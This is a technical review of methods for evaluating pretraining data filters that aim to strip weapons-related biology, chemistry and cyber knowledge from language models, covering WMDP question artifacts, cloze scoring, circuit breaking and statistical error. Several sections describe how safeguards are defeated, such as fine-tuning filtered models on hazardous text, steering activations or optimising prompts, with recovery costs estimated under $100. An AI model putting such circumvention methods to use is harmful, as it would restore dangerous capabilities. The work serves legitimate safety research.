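Li and colleagues built WMDP with academics and technical consultants from organisations including the Center for AI Safety, the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. For each subject, they worked out the steps an attacker would take. In biology, these run from choosing an agent to building, testing and releasing it, and in cybersecurity, from studying a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. The experts then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know for these steps, and at least two experts from different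 organisations checked each question.

A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover closely related knowledge instead. Some cover precursors, such as published research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the development of new ones. Others cover components, such as the payload or trigger of a cyberweapon. In chemistry, where the hazard varies widely within a topic like synthesis, the question writers stopped just short of the most sensitive material. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers reviewed the collection under US export rules.

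Li and colleagues used the discarded questions to test whether the public ones are a good proxy. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and gave them to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning. Both before and after, each model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is reassuring, but it amounts to four comparisons, and the unlearning method suppressed biology knowledge broadly enough to lower both scores. A filter that misses one dangerous topic could lower the public score and leave the private one higher.

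The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions. A month later the project removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to its release notes, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The version Li and colleagues published at a conference that year has 3,668 questions. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the first release.

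| Subject | Questions, first release | Questions, published version | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 65.5 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 44.2 | 54.4 | 59.7 |

GPT-4 is an old model, and current leading models probably answer most of the biology questions correctly. Developers still run the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for example, has a section on it among the biological and chemical evaluations. But a very high score is hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. They consider a low score more informative, since a model that can't answer the questions probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. This makes the test suitable for judging filters, provided that the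 score depends on knowledge.

### Right answers without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. This is probably because question writers add details and qualifications to make the right answer strictly correct, and take less care with the wrong ones. Random guessing would get 25%, so anyone who notices the pattern gains 21 percentage points without knowing any biology.

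That gain is large compared with the effects of the filters. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8%, only seven points above the longest-answer rule. The strongly and weakly filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, both below the rule. The models may not have used the rule at all, but scores on the full set can't show that they didn't use something like it.

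The researchers showed three larger models the four options without the question, to find out how many questions could be answered from the options alone. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3 70B's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before anyone outside the project could have read the benchmark.

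### Removing the questions that models could guess

All three models guessed right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have guessed right on only about 180 questions, so they apparently relied on the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

The rule is lenient because it keeps any question that at least one of the three models missed. The accuracies above imply that the models still answer 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions correctly without reading them. A skilled guesser would therefore score somewhat above 25% on the robust set.

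The rule also removes some questions that do test knowledge. One of them asks what the polymerase of influenza A does, and only one of the options correctly describes how the virus copies itself. A model that knows some virology can pick it without seeing the question. The accuracies on the two parts of the benchmark, in percent, suggest that this is common:

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
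|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the questions that the larger models could guess, and by less than nine points on the rest. Removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the guessable questions if models could answer them from length and phrasing alone. Many must therefore need some biology too, if only enough to recognise which option sounds right. Dropping these questions makes the filter's effect look smaller in points. But the filter removes a little under half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on both the full set and the robust set, so dropping them doesn't much change the assessment of this filter.

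### Hiding the options

The other repair takes the list of options away. In cloze scoring, the model reads only the question, and the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answer texts:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here a is an answer of n tokens, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. In effect, cloze scoring compares the task loss on the right answer with the loss on the wrong ones.

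Dividing by n matters because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 10% and 20%, and another has eight tokens with probabilities of 40% each. The log-probabilities sum to −3.9 and −7.3, so the short answer would score higher on the total. The averages are −2.0 and −0.9, so the long answer scores higher after dividing by n.

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer or those that ask which of the following is worst. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find these and removed 197, leaving 1,076. They did not remove questions for being guessable, so at least 208 guessable ones remain in the cloze set. The filtered models' cloze scores of 24% to 27% suggest that answer length helps them very little, even though the right answer is often the longest and averaging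 can favour long answers with predictable endings.

### Verdicts that depend on the format

The average of the two formats, which the earlier comparison of strong and weak filters used, conceals a disagreement between them. These are the separate accuracies in percent:

| First stage | Final stage | Multiple choice (868) | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 |
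| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 |

The weak filter looks like the best of the four on multiple choice and the worst on cloze. This difference probably doesn't need an explanation, because the four scores in each column lie within three points of one another. Even the same model's score varies slightly between the paper's tables, with the strong filter's multiple-choice accuracy at 35.4% in one and 34.7% in another.

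The disagreement about how much knowledge is left is more serious. The strongly filtered model keeps more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on multiple choice, but none of it on cloze. A developer who ran only one of these tests would conclude that the filter had removed either less than half of the knowledge or all of it, depending on the test.

Some of the filtered models' remaining margin over chance on multiple choice probably comes from guessing based on the options. They score about 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B gets 34% when it sees only the options. The comparison is loose because Llama is a much larger model that knows a lot of biology. A better test would give the filtered models only the options. If they still scored 35%, their score on the full questions would show no knowledge beyond what the options give away.

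Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained, so missing facts evidently explain the filtered model's lower score.

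Whether filtering or circuit breaking looks better also depends on the question format. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text in directions unrelated to the original ones, while keeping its activations on harmless text as they were. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model and compared the result with the filtered models. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, filtering did slightly better on cloze, and both had similarly small effects on general abilities.

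One possible explanation is that a multiple-choice prompt contains four technical answers as well as the question, so it has more hazardous text that can trigger circuit breaking. Circuit breaking can then disrupt even the model's ability to compare options. A filtered model processes the same prompt normally and can use any clues in the options.

Attacks on the prompt didn't settle which safeguard is better either. When the researchers added 16 other questions and their answers before each question, circuit breaking held up better than filtering. When they used an optimisation procedure to find text that elicits right answers, filtering held up better on average. They also altered the models' internal activations, tuning the changes on 32 other questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice but not on cloze. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the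 attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, since restored knowledge should have helped in both formats.

A failed experiment in training on false documents raised the same suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information. One version contained errors subtle enough to escape a non-expert, and the other repeatedly brought up high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training, expecting the filtered models to become even less accurate, but the models' scores on weapons-related biology often went up.

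Training on false documents shouldn't teach a model true facts. The researchers think the biology-flavoured text made the models familiar enough with the concepts to exploit heuristics in the questions. They did not test this, and the rewriting may also have left some true statements in place. Comparing the strong and weak filters gives a little evidence for their explanation, though from only one pair of models. The weak filter left extra harmless biology in the final stage, and its model did nearly eight points better than the strongly filtered one on the 405 guessable questions and no better on the other 868. If familiarity with a subject raises scores by itself, a filter that leaves more harmless biology in the training data will appear to have let more hazardous knowledge through.

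### Scores close to guessing

Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k$$

A filter can only lower the score by taking away knowledge that the unfiltered model had. Here is what happens when a filter removes half of it:

| Answers the unfiltered model knows | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Drop in points |
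|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 32.5% | 28.8% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 15.0 |

In the first row, even a perfect filter could lower the score by only 1.5 points, hardly more than the sampling error with 1,273 questions. The published experiments on weapons filters are uncomfortably close to the top of the table. By this formula, Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model, with an accuracy of 33.7%, could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing. For the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, the figure was about 24% on the robust set and 15% on the cloze set.

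Rathi and Radford's smaller models scored at this floor on medical questions, so they used loss for those models instead. A developer in this position could easily mistake a weak model's low score for evidence that the filter worked. If the unfiltered and filtered models both score 26%, the filter could have removed all of the hazardous data or none of it.

The test started to work at 1.8 billion parameters, where the unfiltered model did substantially better on the medical exams than the filtered ones, which scored near chance. Scores on the retain domain, which included biology, did not noticeably fall. Cloze scoring gave similar results, so the conclusion did not depend on the format in this case.

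The floor still limits what those results can establish. Once two filters have both brought a model down to chance, the questions can't show whether one removed more than the other. This happened with the four filters in *Deep Ignorance* on the cloze set. A model at chance may also retain knowledge too weak to raise its score, and a larger model trained on the same filtered text could use that knowledge to score well above 25%.

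### How much weight the questions can bear

Multiple-choice questions measure a model's recall of facts well and take little effort to run. Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests, has a *WMDP* package that runs each subject with a single command. Each question has one right answer, so nobody has to grade the model's prose, and another team can repeat the test and expect nearly the same score.

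O'Brien and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model could help to make a weapon, which may also depend on interpreting images or using tools. They defend the format because their models were base models, which have learned to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and a standard set of questions is a practical way to compare what such models know. This defence is reasonable for comparing filters, because if two models differ only in their training data, most of the format's quirks affect both.

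Li and colleagues warn that many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably trained on, so a model may answer from memory without understanding the subject. This weakness is useful for judging a hazard filter, because memory of specific papers is much of what the developer wants to remove. However, drawing questions from these papers also makes it easy to build a filter around them, and such a filter could score well but miss other hazardous material. The questions also can't show whether a model would give useful help during an actual project, and a fixed set becomes outdated as threats change.

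Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue more broadly against benchmarks of this kind. They looked at 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning and found that 82% used one set of questions for what the model should forget and another for what it should keep. WMDP and TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, appeared in 31% of the papers. Several papers tested unlearning on WMDP alone, although Li and colleagues had warned that this could create a false sense of safety.

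Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to the questions in several popular benchmarks. They used only questions that an ordinary user might ask, with no jailbreaks, nonsense strings or other languages. Some changes still brought back information the models had supposedly forgotten, and others made models fail on information they should have kept. Methods were especially fragile when a question involved both kinds of information. They call the benchmarks weak measures of progress at best and misleading at worst.

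Hazard filters should be less exposed to the first of these failures, because rewording a question can't bring out a fact the model never learned. Thaker and colleagues describe a model retrained without the unwanted data as the gold standard that unlearning is meant to imitate, and a filtered model meets that standard to the extent that the filter caught the data. Rewording the questions is still a worthwhile check on a filtered model, because a score that changes a lot with the wording is a poor measure of knowledge.

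The criticism of separate forget and retain questions applies fully to filters. Unlearning in the WMDP paper lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and its computer security score from 63.0% to 50.0%. The average over 57 subjects almost completely hid the damage to the two subjects closest to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these overlap so much with WMDP. This keeps the overlap from affecting the retain score, but the test then can't detect whether the filter has made the model useless to a virology student.

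It isn't obvious what virology score a model should get. Thaker and colleagues note that if some retain questions depend on the material a model is supposed to forget, successful forgetting should lower the retain score too. A developer therefore has to decide, preferably before seeing any results, which virology questions the model should still answer correctly, and report the score on those questions separately from both WMDP and the general average.

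## Written answers, supplied documents and fine-tuning as tests

Multiple-choice and cloze questions both supply the right answer and test whether a model ranks it above the wrong ones. Somebody trying to make a weapon has no list of answers to choose from. They would need the model to write out a procedure with every step correct, work out from a vague description why an attempt failed, or find a paper and adapt its method to the available equipment. A model that can recall many facts may be bad at all of these tasks. A filtered model that fails an exam could also still give useful practical advice, and one comparison of written answers provides slight evidence of this.

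### Grading written answers

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 example conversations, then asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of medical questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer yes or no on whether it was factually correct, whether it tried to address the question, and whether it read as fluent English.

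Token filtering made answers four times less relevant and fluent and ten times less correct, according to the paper's text, but the chart's caption gives a factor of three for relevance and fluency and up to 20 for correctness. Such ratios are unstable when few answers are correct. If the unfiltered model answered 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, a tenfold drop would leave 40 correct answers and a twentyfold drop would leave 20, a difference of two percentage points.

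Document filtering did much less damage to written answers, although it had brought the model close to chance on two medical exams. Asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, the document-filtered model correctly recommended anticoagulants but wrongly added physical therapy, while one of the token-filtered models called the clot an infection. Asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly blamed contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, while a token-filtered model blamed bullying and social media. The document filter removed only pages that focused on medical science, so pages that mention blood thinners or food poisoning in passing probably stayed in, which may explain the partly correct answers. Exams ask about more specialised facts, which are more likely to appear only in the removed pages. Five sample questions are weak evidence, but a weapons filter could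 easily have the same weakness, and recall questions written by specialists would tend not to reveal it.

Part of the drop in correctness is really a drop in fluency. If every correct answer is also fluent, then

$$\text{share correct} = \text{share fluent} \times \text{share of fluent answers that are correct}$$

According to the figures in the paper's text, the share of answers that are both fluent and correct falls by a factor of 10, and the share that are fluent falls by a factor of 4, so correctness among the fluent answers falls by a factor of only 2.5. This matters because a little further training may teach a model that can't write sentences with medical words to do so, well before it learns any medicine.

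The grading has other limits. The judge's instructions count an answer as correct if it is true in isolation, even if it doesn't answer the question, so a model can score well with vague remarks about healthy eating. A yes-or-no grade also treats a procedure with one wrong step the same as nonsense. In a laboratory, that step might ruin everything, or the user might notice and fix it, so a developer would want a separate grade for each step. A strong language model surely knows enough to check consumer health advice, but it may not know the details of a dangerous procedure, or may refuse to grade them. A developer would have to compare its grades with those of experts on a sample of answers.

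As a control, Rathi and Radford gave the models about 3,000 general, non-medical instructions. The filtered models did only very slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and since these scores come from a single random seed, the difference may be chance. The damage to the token-filtered models' health answers is too large to attribute to chance, but ranking two similar filters by their written answers would require repeated runs.

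### Tests of practical skill

Companies use harder evaluations for their largest models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) lists several from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with its models. These include long written answers about biological risks, virology troubleshooting with images, and questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Another is ProtocolQA, a set of questions in the biology benchmark LAB-Bench about how to correct a faulty laboratory protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test also covers problems that arise in virology laboratories.

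Agentic tasks also test whether the model can notice and repair its own mistakes, because it works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or biological design software. The most direct test would be a trial in which evaluators randomly assign novices to work with the filtered model, the unfiltered model or a search engine alone, and record how many complete a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. The trial would measure how much the model helps, which is what the developer wants to know, but each group would need about 200 novices to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

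O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford report no agentic tasks or laboratory trials in their filter comparisons. The main obstacle is that models trained for such comparisons are too weak to pass these tests even without filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* process only text, so they can't take a test with photographs, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to act as agents. Rathi and Radford complain that existing evaluations either require capabilities that appear only in large models or measure knowledge rather than capability. Simpler practical tasks might fill some of the gap. For example, a small model with some medical knowledge could perhaps spot which step of a first-aid procedure is out of order, even if it couldn't write the procedure itself.

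### Supplying the answer in a document

A model connected to a search engine can use information it hasn't memorized. To test the effect of filtering in this situation, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested the models twice, "closed-book" with only the question and "open-book" with the abstract as well.

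The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book test. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, impaired answers even when the researchers supplied the abstract, whether they used it alone or combined it with filtering. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on hazardous text and supplied the abstract.

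Even a perfect hazard filter would leave the model able to read, so a high open-book score doesn't mean that the filter sorted its documents badly. A low score would suggest that the filter had also removed the basic biology needed to follow an abstract. The two scores are therefore most useful together. If filtering lowers the closed-book score and leaves the open-book score alone, the model has lost facts. If both fall, it has probably lost some general understanding too.

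The result limits what a developer can claim for a filter, because removing a fact from the training data gives little protection if the model can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably adds little in such a case, since the user could do the search without it. That seems right for a fact stated in one abstract, but less convincing for information scattered over twenty technical papers, which a capable model might be able to put together and a novice couldn't. The open-book test doesn't cover this case, because its questions are trivial once the model has the abstract. A harder version would supply several papers and include questions that can't be answered from any one of them. Filtered models might do much worse on it, since researchers leave out much of the background they expect readers to know.

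If the developer keeps control of the model, its ability to use documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database that only trusted users can access. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models could learn dangerous skills from a few examples found by search. They add that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give the classifiers that monitor its output more to detect. Restricting the database and monitoring output don't help once anyone can download the weights.

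### Fine-tuning until the capability returns

Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. Evaluators measure a filter's resistance to this by fine-tuning the filtered model on text from the forget domain and testing it at intervals. The usual result is the amount of text T* needed to match the unfiltered model:

$$T^{*} = \min\{T : S_{\text{filtered}}(T) \geq S_{\text{unfiltered}}(0)\}$$

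S(T) is a model's score after fine-tuning on T tokens. For loss, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed. Evaluators can also report how much computation or money the fine-tuning takes. The test is informative even if a model's weights stay private, because resistance to fine-tuning is evidence that the knowledge is absent from the model rather than suppressed.

Fine-tuning on harmless text is the clearest way to tell hidden knowledge from new learning. The text teaches the model nothing hazardous, so any improvement on hazardous topics must come from what it already knew. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology did not improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is strong evidence that filtering had kept the model from learning the material and that circuit breaking had only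 hidden it.

Fine-tuning on hazardous text teaches the model new facts, so any filter will eventually fail. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the papers they had used to build their blocklist, for a total of about 305 million tokens. They report that these models still scored below the unfiltered model at the end, while post-training safeguards failed after less than a tenth as much training. Their tests cover only the attacks they tried, and a better attack might succeed sooner.

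Other studies found much faster recovery, or judged similar results more harshly:

| Study | Largest model tested | Outcome measure | Fine-tuning tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B, language | Questions on weapons-related biology | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% |
| *DETER*, document filter | 1.03B, language | Loss on medical articles | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
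| The protein study | 3B, proteins | Loss on viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion | At most 0.44% |

### What counts as recovery

The model in *DETER* recovered after fine-tuning on about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. It was smaller and had been pretrained on far less text, but the gap is still more than a hundredfold when fine-tuning text is measured as a share of pretraining text. Much of the remaining gap may come from how recovery was measured. *DETER* used loss on medical articles, which a model can lower by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. If O'Brien and colleagues had measured loss on biology papers, their filter might also have seemed to fail early.

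The protein models may have needed more text to recover than O'Brien and colleagues used in total, yet *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* concludes that filtering is not durable. The two studies use different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with earlier post-training safeguards, which it easily outperforms. The protein study compares the cost of recovery with what an attacker could afford. Recovery took at most 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which costs under 80 US dollars in rented computing time.

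By that standard, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* isn't strong either. The protein study estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. It treats 305 million tokens as the most that recovery would take, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that many. But even if recovery took several times as much fine-tuning, it would still be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their test was not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

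They expect the hazardous text to be the harder part to obtain. They used a fairly harmless stand-in, and think a comparable collection of hazardous text could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to produce, though nobody knows how good the text would have to be. The protein study leaves out this cost because the viral sequences are mostly public. Recovery costs in the two fields are therefore comparable only if they include the price of the data.

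The unfiltered model's original score is also a somewhat arbitrary target. An attacker could fine-tune an unfiltered model on the same data, so the filter's effect is the difference that remains after both models receive the same training. In the protein study, researchers trained filtered and unfiltered models to predict how mutations affect a protein, using laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. On viral proteins, the filtered model's rank correlation rose by 0.073, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model improved too, and the filtered model still trailed it by 0.091.

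Recovery tests can also compare two filters directly, although the results vary between projects. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with a token filter that replaces medical words with a placeholder needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, or about nine times as many as the document-filtered model. In *DETER*, at about one billion parameters, a model trained with the same kind of token filter needed only 2.2 times as many tokens as a document-filtered model. Both projects used loss on PubMed articles, so the measure doesn't explain the difference, but their models, classifiers and amounts of text removed all differ. *DETER* averages over three fine-tuning seeds but pretrained each model only once, so its averages don't cover variation from pretraining.

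How well a model resists fine-tuning may also depend on what the filter is meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them pretrained without toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model was not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance.

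### Recovery in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models recover with less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining. The protein study found that they need more. It measured the computation needed in exaFLOPs, as a range because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The losses in this table are for viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses:

| Model size | To recover loss on viral proteins | To recover predictions of mutation effects |
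|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3B | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how much text the models were pretrained on. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so a constant amount of fine-tuning becomes a smaller share of pretraining as models grow. The protein study gave every model the same amount of text. *DETER* also scaled text with model size. As its models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, but as a share of pretraining it fell about twelvefold.

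Larger models also use more computation per token, so they take more computation to train even on the same amount of text. The three-billion-parameter protein model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which contains the smaller model's entire range. The loss results therefore show that the larger model took more computation to train, but not that it needed more text.

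The smaller protein models still differ from the language models in *DETER*. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the computation needed to undo filtering in the protein models rose about tenfold, far more than the extra computation per token can explain. The protein study's explanation is that larger models learn faster from each fine-tuning step but also start further behind, because filtering lowers their performance more. Which effect is larger could depend on the subject and the filter. In *DETER*, the text needed to undo token filtering rose from 0.16 to 0.23 million tokens, although the researchers also made that filter stricter for the largest model.

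### What a filtered model can still represent

Wei and colleagues studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from the training data. Wei and colleagues' test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations, and the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

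The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on some viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. When the test virus was another species of the same genus, the model predicted its sequence as accurately as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end processor. When they held back a whole genus, recovery was much weaker. In one virus family, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced perplexity (the exponential of loss) by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. A recovery test on language models could hold back topics in the same way. If fine-tuning on some hazardous topics restored the model's ability on a topic absent from the fine-tuning text, the model must have kept some knowledge of that topic or inferred it from the others.

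Fine-tuning also improved Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects, from a rank correlation of 0.034 to 0.164. But Wei and colleagues got useful predictions without changing the model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal activations, on a few hundred laboratory measurements from each dataset. With this probe, the filtered model did about as well as a model trained without such filtering. The low score that had made the filter look successful was based on the model's output probabilities, which missed much of the information about mutation effects in its activations.

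The activations may have contained general rules about proteins, learned from the genomes that remained in Evo 2's training data, rather than knowledge of the missing viruses. The measurements used to fit the probe also supply information. The comparison model, ESM 2, was trained on proteins and has a different design, so comparing it with Evo 2 can't show exactly what the filter removed. To find that out, researchers would have to fit the same probe to two versions of Evo 2 that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

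The evidence from language models is weaker. Rathi and Radford found that probes could distinguish medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and that the gap was smaller in larger models. This doesn't mean that the filter failed, because recognising that a word is medical takes far less knowledge than knowing how to treat a disease. A probe trained to distinguish true medical statements from false ones would be a better test, if the evaluator also ran it on the unfiltered model.

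## Random variation between runs and how many runs are needed

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed will produce models with different scores on any of these tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on fine-tuning, reports that its researchers had treated every gap between two training recipes as real without running any recipe twice. When they did, scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars implied. A filter's measured effect is also a gap between two scores, so a developer needs to know how large a gap chance can produce.

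### Where the error comes from

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the value that unlimited testing would give. For a model-level metric, it has at least four sources:

| What could have been different | Standard error | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the evaluator asked | σ_q / √N | Ask more questions |
| Which seed trained the model | σ_s / √n | Train more models |
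| Which checkpoint the evaluator scored | σ_c / √(nK) | Average several late checkpoints |
| Which prompt the evaluator used | σ_p / √P | Average several wordings |

Here N is the number of questions, n the number of training runs, K the number of checkpoints scored in each run and P the number of prompts. Each σ is the standard deviation from that source alone. If the sources are independent, their squares add up:

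$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}$$

Suppose the four errors for one model are 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 points, which combine to a total error of 1.9 points. Using four times as many questions would reduce the total to 1.3, but four times as many training runs would only reduce it to 1.7. On a small benchmark, extra runs therefore help little until the evaluator has reduced the error from the questions.

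With right-or-wrong scoring, the usual estimate of the question error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that p(1 − p) combines two things: some questions are harder than others, and a model's answer to the same question can vary. Some of that second part is seed variation, so adding a separate seed error to this estimate counts some of the variation twice and makes the total slightly too large.

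Training more models never reveals the question error, because every model answers the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. Retesting them on the same questions would always give a two-point gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. This matters for WMDP because its questions are only a sample of the knowledge that a filter should remove.

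The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Hazard questions are probably grouped too, since a filter that misses one topic affects every question about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, which creates a similar problem, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

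### Comparing models question by question

If two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores on each question before averaging. Miller calls this a free reduction in error. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. It is usually positive, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Here is an invented result on 868 questions:

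| | Filtered model right | Filtered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model right | 210 | 160 |
| Unfiltered model wrong | 90 | 408 |

The unfiltered model scores 42.6% and the filtered one 34.6%, a gap of 8.1 points before rounding. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 2.3 points. But the 618 questions on which the models agree add nothing to the gap, however hard or easy they are. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the models got right, the paired standard error is

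$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

which is 1.8 points here. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a gap is usually close to the ordinary error of one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Near the level of guessing the correlation is probably lower, since two models that guess have little reason to be right on the same questions.

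Pairing reduces the error from the questions but barely changes the seed error. It removes the prompt error only to the extent that a prompt raises or lowers both models' scores equally. For example, switching from multiple choice to cloze lowered the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models more than the score of their unfiltered model.

### How certain the Anthropic figures are

Chen and colleagues calculated their relative score of 0.67, a reduction of 33%, as (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25), and gave each of the two accuracies as ± 0.4 points. If each ± is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the relative score R is approximately

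$$SE_R = \frac{\sqrt{0.4^2 + (0.67 \times 0.4)^2}}{8.7} = 0.055$$

The reduction is then 33%, with a standard error of about 5.5 points and a 95% interval from about 22% to 44%. The standard error is much larger than 0.4 because the calculation divides by a margin of only 8.7 points.

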